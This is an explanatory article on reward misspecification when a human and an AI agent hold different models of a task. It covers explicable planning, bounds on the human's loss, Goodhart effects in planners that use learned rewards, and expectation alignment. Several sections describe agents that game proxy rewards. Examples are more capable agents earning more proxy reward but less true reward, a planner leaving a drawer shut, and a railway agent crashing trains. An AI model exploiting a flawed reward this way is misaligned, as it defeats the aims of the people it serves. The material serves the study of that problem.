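# Reward misspecification between a human's model and an AI agent's model, and planning under value bounds

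## What does it mean for a human and an agent to have different models of a task?

Reward misspecification occurs when an AI agent optimises the reward a person gave it and the resulting behaviour is not what the person wanted. Most accounts attribute this to the reward, because the person left something out or wrote down a rough stand-in for a more complicated wish. A person can also be wrong about the task or about what the agent can do, so even a carefully chosen reward may lead to unexpected behaviour. Some AI planning researchers study this situation by giving the human and the agent separate models of the same task. An agent that has both models can look for behaviour that fits the human's expectations, while a *value bound*, a minimum score in one of the models, limits how much value it gives up to do so.

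### A task as a Markov decision process

*Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) describes a robot arm that has to hand a box to a person working beside it. The robot can set the box down near her, where there is a small risk of tipping over a cup, or farther away. She expects it to choose the near spot. The risk is negligible if the cup is empty, but a full cup could spill and give someone an electric shock, and she cannot tell from her side of the table whether it is full.

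The standard formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts, $M = \langle S, \mathcal{A}, T, r, \gamma \rangle$:

- $S$, the states: every situation that can arise, such as "box in the gripper, cup upright" or "box near the person, cup on its side".
- $\mathcal{A}$, the actions: place near, place far, drive the base somewhere else.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the dynamics: the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
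- $r(s, a)$, the reward: a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor: a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier.

A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its *value* is the discounted sum of rewards that it earns on average from a given starting state:

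$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, \pi(s_t)) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The same quantity satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits it into the reward for the current step and the discounted value of wherever that step leads:

$$V^\pi(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V^\pi(s')$$

An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state. A task may have several.

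Discounting changes what an agent does. A reward of 100 that lies ten steps ahead adds about 90 to the present value if $\gamma = 0.99$, but only about 60 if $\gamma = 0.95$. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes discounting as equivalent to a chance of $1-\gamma$, at every step, that the agent falls into a "death" state and earns nothing more. Under this interpretation, an agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ plans as though the task will last 20 steps on average, and an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ as though it will last 100.

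In the handover, suppose that delivering the box earns a reward of 100, that a spill earns −500 instead, and that the robot tips the cup one time in ten. Discounting hardly matters over such a short task, so placing the box near the person has an expected value of $0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times (-500) = 40$.

### The agent's model and the human's model

The human and the agent each have their own MDP. The agent plans with the *agent's model*, $M_A = \langle S, \mathcal{A}, T_A, r_A, \gamma_A \rangle$. The *human's model*, $M_H = \langle S, \mathcal{A}, T_H, r_H, \gamma_H \rangle$, represents what the human believes about the task and the agent, and her expectations follow from it. Every policy $\pi$ therefore has two values, $V_A^\pi$ and $V_H^\pi$. Hanni and colleagues treat the human as a rational observer, so she most expects behaviour that is optimal in $M_H$.

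They also keep the states and actions the same in both models and let the other three parts differ. In the cup example, the person's ignorance about the water therefore has to enter $M_H$, slightly oddly, as a belief about dynamics, namely that near placement always leaves the table dry.

Differences in dynamics are the easiest to picture. In *Explicable Policy Search*, Gong and Zhang imagine a drone that must reach a destination in a heavy wind that the person watching doesn't know about. She expects a nearly straight flight, which the wind may make impossible. The drone can fly a smooth curve, which is more efficient, or a zigzag, which probably looks more like the flight she expected.

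For differences in reward, Hanni and colleagues supply a grid world in which a robot travels along the edge of a cliff to a goal. In the agent's model an ordinary step costs 1. In the human's model a step right beside the cliff costs 10 and a step one row farther in costs 5, because she takes the ground there to be uneven and hard to cross. The agent's best route hugs the edge, while she expects it to stay as far away as it can. (She also believes that the robot may slip, so in this example the dynamics differ as well.)

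The discount factors can differ even when the human and the agent agree about everything else. Suppose a robot can bring one tool at once, for a reward of 70, or spend ten steps collecting the whole set, for a reward of 100. With $\gamma_A = 0.99$ the set is worth about 90, so the agent collects it. With $\gamma_H = 0.95$ it is worth about 60, so the human expects the single tool, though neither is mistaken about what any action does. Gong and Zhang exclude this case by assuming one discount factor for both models. By contrast, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, let the available actions differ as well, since people often credit a robot with abilities it lacks.

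Some mismatches fall outside the MDP. In *Explicability?*, a taxonomy of the field, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) include the observer's computing power among the possible causes of surprise. Two chess players have the same model of chess, but the weaker one will still find some of the stronger one's moves baffling. Almost all the work they survey assumes a perfectly rational observer, which excludes this source of surprise.

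In the handover the dynamics and the reward differ together. The values below are illustrative and come from no experiment.

| Policy | Value in the agent's model | Value in the human's model |
|---|---|---|
| Place the box near, beside the cup | 40 | 100 |
| Place the box far off | 100 | 30 |
| Drive round, then place the box near | 88 | 85 |

In the agent's model, a delivered box earns 100 at either spot, but the water lowers the reward for near placement to 40. Driving around reduces the reward by 12 and lets the arm reach the near spot without passing the cup. In the human's model, nothing can spill. Near placement earns 100, and far placement earns only 30 because she believes the robot's job is to bring things within reach. The detour reduces the reward by 15.

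The agent's best policy is therefore the one that she expects least. Driving round isn't the best policy in either model, but it is close to the best in both. Hanni and colleagues saw a similar result in an experiment with a physical robot that had to bring a napkin to a user whose table also held a vase of water. The user expected the arm to reach any spot within its length, but the vase was in the way. Under one setting of the bound, the robot moved its base closer to her and then put the napkin beside her plate.

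The agent's model may also be flawed. Work of this kind usually assumes that the agent's model describes the world correctly. That assumption has a clear meaning for the dynamics, but a reward cannot be correct in the same sense. Hanni and colleagues call the agent's reward and discount factor "engineered", meaning that a designer chose them. If the designer had forgotten to penalise spilt water, near placement would be worth 100 in both models, and comparing them would not reveal the danger.

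### Two meanings of "the human's reward"

The symbol $r_H$ can stand for either what the human wants or what the human believes the agent's reward to be. The person at the table may be happy to stretch for the box, but still believe that somebody programmed the robot to bring things within reach and be startled when it doesn't. Far placement loses her 70 points of something she cares about if the 30 in the table represents her wishes, but only confuses her for a moment if it represents her beliefs about the robot.

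In research on misspecified objectives, having different models of a task means having different models of what the human wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a two-player game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward is. In the paper's example, a robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but should not come to want coffee itself.

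*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) likewise separates the true reward from the *proxy* that a designer writes down. In its example, a designer named Alice has grass and dirt paths in mind when she writes a reward for a mobile robot. The robot later encounters lava, for which her proxy gives no sensible reward, and drives into it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes the same distinction. The true reward expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes but is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy.

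Safe explicable planning maximises value in the human's model, subject to a bound on value in the agent's model. There, Hanni and colleagues instead define $r_H$ as the human's belief about the agent's reward function, and the 30 in the table has that sense. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the clearest treatment of the distinction. It separates three models: the robot's own, the human's own (her goals and abilities), and the human's model of the robot. The robot can carry out plans made in its own model, and the human can carry out plans made in hers. The human's model of the robot contains only her expectations, so the robot may be unable to carry out some of the plans in it.

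Two works are harder to place. Gong and Zhang call $r_H$ the human's own reward and mention "personal preferences" as a reason why it differs from the agent's, which sounds like a want. Yet they use it to predict what she expects the agent to do, and they ask people which of two behaviours is more *expected*, not which one they prefer. An earlier version, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, lists the human's reward function as one of two sources of bias. Calling it a bias makes more sense if the reward is meant to explain her expectations than if it describes what she wants.

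In Mechergui and Sreedharan's account, expectation alignment means that the agent's behaviour produces the outcomes the human had in mind. The human writes the reward herself, choosing one she expects to lead to those outcomes given what she believes about the agent. She therefore knows the agent's reward, but it may not bring about the outcomes she wants.

The difference matters when an agent gives up some value in its own model to gain value in the human's. That trade makes the agent more predictable, and perhaps more trusted, if $r_H$ is a belief about the agent, but if $r_H$ is what the human wants, it gives her more of what the agent was there to provide. Researchers can measure the two kinds of agreement separately. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a study by Yuan and colleagues that tracked both how well people estimated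 the robot's values and how closely the robot's values matched the true ones. The humans and the robot both showed signs of learning about each other.

### Where the two-model view came from

The planning side of this work began at Arizona State University around 2015. In earlier work on human-aware planning, robots already modelled a person's abilities and intentions so that they could help her or at least keep out of her way. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) argued in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* that a robot also needs a model of how the person sees it.

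Their example is a robot that has to darken a bright room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the light bulbs. Breaking the bulbs may be the easiest plan if the robot has trouble moving about, but the people in the room may not know it has that trouble. They called a plan *explicable* to the extent that people could tell what its actions were for. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) measured explicability as a plan's distance from the one the human expects. In its user studies, with a simulated car and a physical delivery robot, explicable plans scored higher on explicability than optimal ones. Gong and Zhang extended the idea to MDPs in 2022.

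The worry about misspecified objectives is much older. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace it to the myth of King Midas and to Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who cannot interfere with a machine had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the modern version, in which a designer may specify an objective that leads to harm even if the agent learns perfectly from unlimited data. This work concerns the gap between the reward someone wrote and the reward they meant. It seldom considers what the human believes about the agent, although inverse reward design comes close, since Alice, the designer in its example, writes her reward for a world without lava.

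*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) tries to combine the two lines of research. Suppose a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. She wants good tea leaves but doesn't say so, and the robot's easiest plan uses the poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. She then suggests a plan in which the robot fetches a ladder, climbs it and takes down the good leaves. She doesn't know that the robot cannot climb ladders. The robot cannot follow her plan, but if it knows what she believes about it, it can simulate the plan in her model, see that it ends with tea made from good leaves, and look for another way to get them. The simulated plan also ends with a ladder beside the cupboard, and the robot still has to find out whether she cares about that.

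## Why does the agent's best plan score badly in the human's model?

In the handover, the agent's best plan, far placement, is worth only 30 in the human's model, where near placement is worth 100. The *human's loss* is the best value available in the human's model minus the value, in that same model, of the agent's best policy $\pi_A$:

$$\text{Loss}_H = \max_\pi V_H^\pi - V_H^{\pi_A}$$

The loss for the handover is $100 - 30 = 70$. The loss is never negative, and is zero when the agent's best policy is also a best policy in the human's model. The calculation is the same whether $r_H$ stands for her wishes or her beliefs about the agent.

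### How large the loss can be

Suppose the two models have the same dynamics and discount factor, and their rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action. A policy then visits the same states with the same probabilities in both models, so its two values can differ only because of the rewards. The rewards contribute a difference of at most $\varepsilon$ at the first step, $\gamma\varepsilon$ at the second, $\gamma^2\varepsilon$ at the third, and so on, so the two values differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

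Let $\pi_H$ be a best policy in the human's model. Moving it into the agent's model changes its value by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. In the agent's model $\pi_A$ is at least as good, and moving $\pi_A$ back into the human's model again changes the value by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$:

$$V_H^{\pi_H} \le V_A^{\pi_H} + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \le V_A^{\pi_A} + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \le V_H^{\pi_A} + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

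The human's loss is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 4 for $\gamma = 0.95$ and 20 for $\gamma = 0.99$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 20 in the first case and 100 in the second, so the bound is a fifth of the maximum in both.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the same argument for an agent that trains in an approximate model and then acts in the real one. The algebra doesn't depend on which model is correct, so the argument also applies when the human's model is the wrong one.

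A planner can lose this much. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on when agents can trust learned models of the world, gives a one-step example with two actions. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the human's rewards for them are 0.2 and 0, and the agent's are 0.1 and 0.1. Because the actions tie in the agent's model, it may choose the second, which loses 0.2, or $2\varepsilon$, in the human's model. If the agent faces the same choice at every step forever and always chooses the second action, the loss reaches the full $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

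In the handover, the discrepancies are much bigger. Near placement is worth 60 more in the human's model than in the agent's, and far placement is worth 70 less. Together, these discrepancies allow a loss of up to 130. The actual loss is 70 because far placement scores 60 higher than near placement in the agent's model, which offsets part of the 130.

### Errors in the dynamics

A difference in dynamics can do more damage than a difference in reward, because one unexpected transition affects every reward that comes after it. For a task of $H$ steps without discounting, and rewards between 0 and $R$, Zhu and colleagues bound the difference between a policy's values in two models by

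$$|V_A^\pi - V_H^\pi| \le H\varepsilon_r + \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,R\,\varepsilon_p$$

Here $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest difference in reward between the two models, and $\varepsilon_p$ is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event at the next step. The human's loss can again be up to twice the bound.

The square arises because a wrong transition can affect every later reward. After the first action $H-1$ rewards remain, after the second $H-2$, and so on down to zero, for a total of $H(H-1)/2$. The table gives both parts of the bound for $R = 1$ and errors of 0.01.

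| Steps in the task | Part due to reward error | Part due to dynamics error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 49.5 |

Making the task ten times as long multiplies the reward part by 10 and the dynamics part by 110. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same pattern for discounted tasks, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of the number of steps.

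The gap between the values in the two models does grow with the number of steps, at least at first. Zhu and colleagues construct a chain in which the agent earns a reward at every step after the first in one model. In the other model, each move may take the agent into a state where it earns nothing more, as when a person thinks that a reliable robot might break down at any moment. If the reward is 1 and the chance of entering that state is 1% per move, the two values differ by 0.44 over 10 steps and by 36.6 over 100 steps.

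That is less than the 49.5 in the table because the agent can fall only once, whereas the bound counts a new error at every step, even after the two models have diverged. Lobel and Parr correct for this double counting, and their tighter bound gives exactly 36.6 for the chain. The correction matters most when $\gamma$ is close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same 1% error in the dynamics, the original discounted bound, the simulation lemma, allows a value error of 99 out of a possible 100, which rules out almost nothing. Lobel and Parr's bound allows about 50.

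Even a tight bound limits the loss without ruling it out. Zhu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small error in the dynamics can reverse the order of two actions, and that completely wrong dynamics can leave the value of every policy unchanged. Whether the order holds depends on how the error compares with one plan's advantage over the other. If one plan outscores another in the agent's model by more than the sum of their value errors, it also outscores it in the human's model. Far placement outscores near placement by 60 in the agent's model, but their value errors add up to 130, so the agent could not have relied on that order holding in the human's model, where it reverses.

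### Why optimisation makes it worse

The planner picks the plan with the highest value in the agent's model. That value is the plan's value in the human's model plus an error, so plans with large positive errors are more likely to be chosen. The search therefore tends to return plans that the agent's model overvalues most relative to the human's model. As a result, these bounds are not necessarily pessimistic, and the loss may exceed the average error, which would be a reasonable estimate if the agent picked its plans at random.

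If 1,000 plans are equally good in the human's model, and the agent's model values each with an error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the plan that ranks highest in the agent's model has an error of about 3.2 on average. A random plan's error averages 0. With only 10 plans, the top plan's error would average about 1.5, so the more plans the agent searches, the larger the error in the plan it picks.

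This makes the agent's forecast too optimistic, but it doesn't by itself make the plan bad. If the plans' real values vary as much as the errors do, and independently of them, about half of the chosen plan's lead is real. More search then still helps, but less than the agent's model predicts. More search does harm only if the plans that the agent's model overrates most also tend to be poor ones.

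The agent's best plan often scores badly in the human's model, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Optimising a proxy improves the true objective at first, but then the correlation between them breaks down and further optimisation makes the true objective worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found this with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also describes this breakdown. A proxy may track the true reward well under some base policy, yet an agent that optimises only the proxy can end up with less true reward than the base policy earned.

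Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explain this by scarce resources. In their model, the human cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but the robot's proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes trade off against one another. If the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. This is because if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

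Their main theorem gives the condition under which this causes an arbitrarily large loss of human utility. Roughly, human utility must be unacceptable whenever any attribute reaches an extreme, and the neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough. They illustrate this with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, total utility rises, levels off and then drops. The theorem assumes a robot that increases its proxy as far as possible, which a planner with a short task or few options may never do.

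In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the true return. They proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks every policy just as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. This is because a policy's return is a linear function of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. If two linear functions increase in different directions, some change in these frequencies raises one and lowers the other. Inexact but unhackable proxies do exist if the agent can choose only among deterministic policies, or among a finite set of policies.

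This result concerns only the direction of the change. A proxy within 0.001 of the true reward everywhere is still hackable by this definition, although the loss from optimising it is at most $0.002/(1-\gamma)$.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four environments with flawed rewards and tested agents of different capability in them. They varied the size of the agent's model, the fineness of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of its training. The more capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward than the weaker ones. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly and qualitatively past a certain level of capability, and the true reward fell sharply. Good results with a weak planner are therefore poor evidence that the same reward will work for a strong one.

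### An experiment with planners and learned rewards

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) ran the most direct test of this effect in planning. Their planner searches with a reward learned from people's preferences, and they score its behaviour with the task's true reward. In the main experiments, the planner uses the true simulator, so its dynamics are correct and only the learned reward can be wrong.

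The planner uses Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI), starting from a *cloned policy* that imitates recorded behaviour. At each step it makes 256 noisy copies of that policy's plan for the next 20 steps, scores each copy with the learned reward, and executes the first action of their weighted average. A plan with score $\hat J$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\hat J/\lambda}$. The temperature $\lambda$ controls how strongly the search favours high scores. At $\lambda = 3$ (gentle search) many plans influence the average, while at $\lambda = 0.01$ (hard search) the top-scoring ones dominate. Training language models on human feedback weights their outputs towards high scores in the same exponential form, and *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows that this weighting can also amplify a misspecified reward in those models.

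The tasks included two simulated walkers, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and a robot arm opening a drawer, sliding a plate or opening a window. The walkers' rewards came from crowd workers' comparisons of 2,000 pairs of clips. The workers agreed with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. For the arm, a noisy synthetic teacher labelled up to 2,000 pairs and agreed with the true ranking on 86–88% of them. The two researchers also labelled several hundred arm clips without knowing which clip was better, and agreed with the true ranking on about 97% of the pairs they felt able to decide.

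The table gives the average true return. The "perfect scorer" plans with the true reward, and the last row shows the planner that Bakshi and Bose propose.

| Planner | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planning | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Perfect scorer, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
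| Learned reward, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned reward, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Calibrated planner | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

Hard search with a learned reward did worse than no planning in every column. The worst case was the drawer with human labels, where hard search returned 216, 76% below the cloned policy's 898. Hard search left the drawer shut in all 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it every time. On the hopper, hard search lowered the return even with the perfect scorer, because a 20-step plan is too short to show that the hopper will fall over later. Some of the hopper's loss is therefore unrelated to the reward.

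The usual check on a learned reward, its accuracy on held-out labelled pairs, did not reveal the problem. The rewards ranked the right clip higher in 75–97% of those pairs, and the reward learned from human labels was the most accurate but the worst for planning. The problem seems to come from the 55 of 300 pairs that the labeller called too close to decide. When Bakshi and Bose dropped those pairs and put the remaining ones in the true order, hard search never opened the drawer. When they dropped 55 random pairs instead, it opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. A planner compares many similar plans, so it needs the order of close pairs like these.

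A learned reward's accuracy on old data can also be a poor predictor of its accuracy on the planner's proposals. The reward trained on 500 drawer labels picked the right clip 88% of the time, but its correlation with the true return across those proposals was only 0.07. For the hopper, the correlation was higher on the proposals (0.66) than on the labelled data (0.08). Bakshi and Bose prove that when a plan is drawn with the planner's weights, strengthening the search raises its expected true return if and only if the learned and true returns are positively correlated under those weights.

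Bakshi and Bose's proposed planner limits how far the weights may move from an equal weighting of the 256 proposals. This distance, $s$, is 0 when all plans count equally and about 16 when one plan has all the weight. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the reward's errors across the proposals. Bakshi and Bose prove that the true gain from searching is at least the estimated gain minus $\sigma s$, and that no better guarantee is possible if only $\sigma$ is known. The best guarantee comes from weighting each plan in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, giving no weight to plans below the cut-off, and setting the temperature $\lambda$ so that $\lambda s = \sigma$. If $\sigma$ is as large as the spread of the scores, the best guarantee comes from not searching.

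The planner still has to estimate $\sigma$, which it does from a ranking of 100 pairs of its own proposals. If the learned reward orders a share $c$ of the pairs correctly, the estimated correlation is $\sin(\pi(c - \tfrac12))$, or 0.71 for 75 correct pairs. The planner turns off the search if 50 or fewer are correct.

With this calibration, the arm completed the drawer and plate tasks in every run and kept 86–94% of the cloned policy's return, partly because the planner sometimes did not search. For the drawer task with human labels, it did not search in any calibration, so it did no better than averaging the noisy proposals. On the window task, this caution also led to a lower return than ordinary hard search, which had raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392.

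Most of those rankings used the true return, which a deployed robot doesn't have. When one of the researchers ranked the 100 pairs for a reward trained on his own labels, the planner relied on that reward too heavily and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it succeeded in all 10. A person can't detect the reward's errors if they make the same ones themselves. Labels on clips of the planner's own behaviour helped more. When half of the 500 drawer labels were for such clips, hard search scored 834 instead of 504.

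The effect also appeared when the planner used a learned model of the dynamics, and when it scored the drawer task from camera images. All the experiments ran in simulation, with small networks and usually 10 runs per condition, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The comparison with the perfect scorer is stronger evidence, because on the cheetah, drawer and plate tasks, the same search worsened results with a learned reward but improved them with the true reward.

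### Treating means as ends

Some errors in a reward come from the person's own ideas about how to reach a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies rewards that confuse *terminal goals*, which someone wants for their own sake, with *instrumental goals*, which are steps toward them. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like the taste or may be thinking of her health, and an assistant that can't tell which may learn to reward the wrong thing.

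The example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives a reward of 0 and has only a small probability of leaving when it tries. If it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, where it receives a reward of −1 per step and can stay for any number of steps. From there it can move to the terminal goal, collect a large reward, and return to the common state.

Suppose the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100 and the large reward is 100. An agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step on average. Suppose also that the proxy gives 5 for the instrumental goal instead of −1 and matches the true reward everywhere else. Under the proxy, staying at the instrumental goal forever earns 5 per step and moving on earns about 1.03, so the agent stays. Its true return is −1 per step, the lowest of any policy.

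An error of 6 is large compared with what an agent can earn, which averages less than 1 per step because the agent can collect the reward of 100 only rarely. The earlier bound still holds, since an error of 6 allows a loss of up to 12 per step and the actual loss is about 2, but it is too loose to rule out a bad plan.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the three-state task. Their proxy blends each state's true reward with its value, meaning the rewards that the state leads to later. However small the share of value in the blend, the best policy for the proxy earns −1 if the terminal reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

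They also show how such a proxy can arise. A standard reward-learning method assumes that people compare short clips by the rewards in them. If people also consider where each clip leads, and the clips are single steps from the same starting state, then with unlimited data the method learns the value of each state in place of the reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

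The misalignment theorems cover only the three-state task. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the high-reward states are hard to revisit and some useful but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* fits that description. An agent has to climb a ladder to get a key, and an agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

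### Rare errors that are very large

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* why it isn't enough to check that a reward is rarely wrong, which is the usual test. They suppose that researchers can guarantee that the agent's values pass some test of similarity to human values, and ask whether a *catastrophic* proxy, one that drives human value to its lowest possible level when optimised without limit, could still pass.

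In a railway example, an agent controls two switches as two trains approach a junction. The humans assign a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one turning, depending on which train it is, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. An agent that agrees with the humans on three of the four outcomes (75%) but assigns the crash a 1 will crash the trains, because it values that outcome most.

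In a finite world where humans consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows even one state to be wrong. Ten switches have 1,024 possible outcomes, so allowing an error rate of 0.1% would be enough. In a bounded, continuous world, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows disagreement on some share of states, however small. The proof constructs such a proxy by adding a very thin spike to the human's value function at the worst state.

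A further result extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to agents that care about every attribute humans care about but weigh them differently. A restaurant agent with a fixed budget might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet still sacrifice all of the satisfaction to serve more meals. How bad the outcome can get depends on the worst state in which no attribute can improve without another declining.

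These proofs show that catastrophic proxies exist. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show how likely training is to produce one, and they call the spiked proxy unnatural. They also assume that the agent can reach every state and optimises without limit.

### When small reward errors are harmless

No one writes down a reward exactly, but many systems with approximate rewards work well enough. The bounds support the view that small errors are usually harmless, provided that the largest error is small and not just the average. If the railway agent's values had been within 0.1 of the humans' for every outcome, the crash could have scored at most 0.1, and the agent would never have chosen it. At worst, both trains going straight and the better of the single turns would have tied at 0.8, with a loss of 0.2.

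The error must also be small compared with the differences between policies. If the agent's best policy leads every alternative by more than $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in the agent's model, it is also the best policy in the human's model and the loss is zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, a lead of just over 0.4 is enough, on a scale that runs to 20. The three-state task and the robot on the cliff path both fall far short of the required lead. On the cliff path, a step beside the edge has a penalty of 1 in the agent's model and 10 in the human's. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the lead would have to exceed 360, which is more than the discounted penalty of 200 for walking beside the cliff forever in the human's model.

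All of this assumes that the two models have the same dynamics. If they don't, a small reward error is reassuring only for short tasks, because the dynamics error can soon have a larger effect.

An agent that has the human's model can evaluate its plan in both models before acting and calculate the loss directly, as with the 70 points in the handover, so it doesn't need to rely on a worst-case bound. The bounds matter more when the agent has only an estimate of the human's reward, but the largest error is then hard to know because it may be in a state that nobody thought to ask about.

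## When is a reward misspecified if the human is wrong about the world?

If a human writes an agent's reward but is wrong about what the agent's actions do, it is hard to say what is wrong with the reward, because it would have worked perfectly in the world as she pictures it. In their work on expectation alignment, Mechergui and Sreedharan judge the reward by whether it leads to the outcomes she had in mind.

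### Expectations as limits on where the agent goes

They describe those outcomes with *occupancy frequencies*, which measure how often a policy visits a state, with later visits counting less:

$$x^\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

A state that the agent never enters has a frequency of 0, and one that it is certain to visit only once, after three steps, has a frequency of $\gamma^3$. If $x^\pi(s,a)$ is the frequency of visits to $s$ on which the agent takes action $a$, the policy's value is the sum of $x^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all states and actions.

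An *expectation* $\langle S_e, \mathcal{O}, k \rangle$ consists of a set of states, a comparison such as $=$ or $>$, and a number to compare with the total frequency of those states. In the handover, $\langle \{\text{cup on its side}\}, =, 0 \rangle$ means the robot must never tip the cup, and $\langle \{\text{box near}\}, >, 0 \rangle$ means it must sometimes put the box near the person. The human's *expectation set* contains all such requirements. Mechergui and Sreedharan don't assume that people keep such a list in their heads. People also couldn't give the robot the full list, because it might be very long and they would leave out anything they thought impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table.

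A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy the human thinks the agent might choose, given that reward, meets all her expectations in her own model. A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal in the agent's model breaks at least one of her expectations in that model, even if the agent picks a different optimal policy that meets them all.

The agent must then find an *expectation-aligned* policy, which meets all the human's expectations in the agent's model, or recognise that there isn't one. Unlike explicable behaviour, such a policy only has to match her expectations about outcomes, so the agent may reach them by a route she finds baffling.

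Under these definitions, a reward can fail because the human is wrong about the task, mispredicts how the agent chooses among plans, or makes mistakes in working out the consequences, which is easy to do when probabilities are involved. The definitions don't cover typing errors or bugs in the reward code.

### The two switches

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in some tasks every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. In their example, an agent can press the left switch, which leads to an unsafe end state, or the right switch, which leads to a safe one. The agent can do nothing more in either state. The supervisor wants the safe state but believes that the left switch leads there.

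Rewards in this framework belong to a state and an action together. The end states have no actions, so any reward for this task comes down to two numbers, $r(\text{left})$ and $r(\text{right})$. The proof takes three steps:

1. In the supervisor's model, only pressing left meets her expectations. A human-sufficient reward must therefore make left a best action, so $r(\text{left}) \ge r(\text{right})$.
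2. The same two numbers apply in the agent's model, so left is a best action there too.
3. In the agent's model, left leads to the unsafe state. An optimal policy breaks her expectations, and the reward is misspecified.

Equality in the first step is enough if the supervisor expects the agent to break ties in her favour. If she thinks the agent might choose any optimal policy, left has to be strictly better. She would reject a reward that favoured the right switch, even though it would get her what she wants, because in her model that switch leads to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it no longer makes sense to speak of one "true" reward. The expectation set is what carries over from her model to the agent's.

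The proof depends on where the rewards are attached. If the end states could carry rewards, a reward of 1 for the safe state and 0 for the unsafe one would work in both models. Rewarding the switch instead treats a means as an end, the error that Marklund and colleagues study. More generally, if there is one state to reach and some states to avoid, and both models have a policy that does this, then a reward of 1 for the state to reach and a large enough penalty for the states to avoid works in both.

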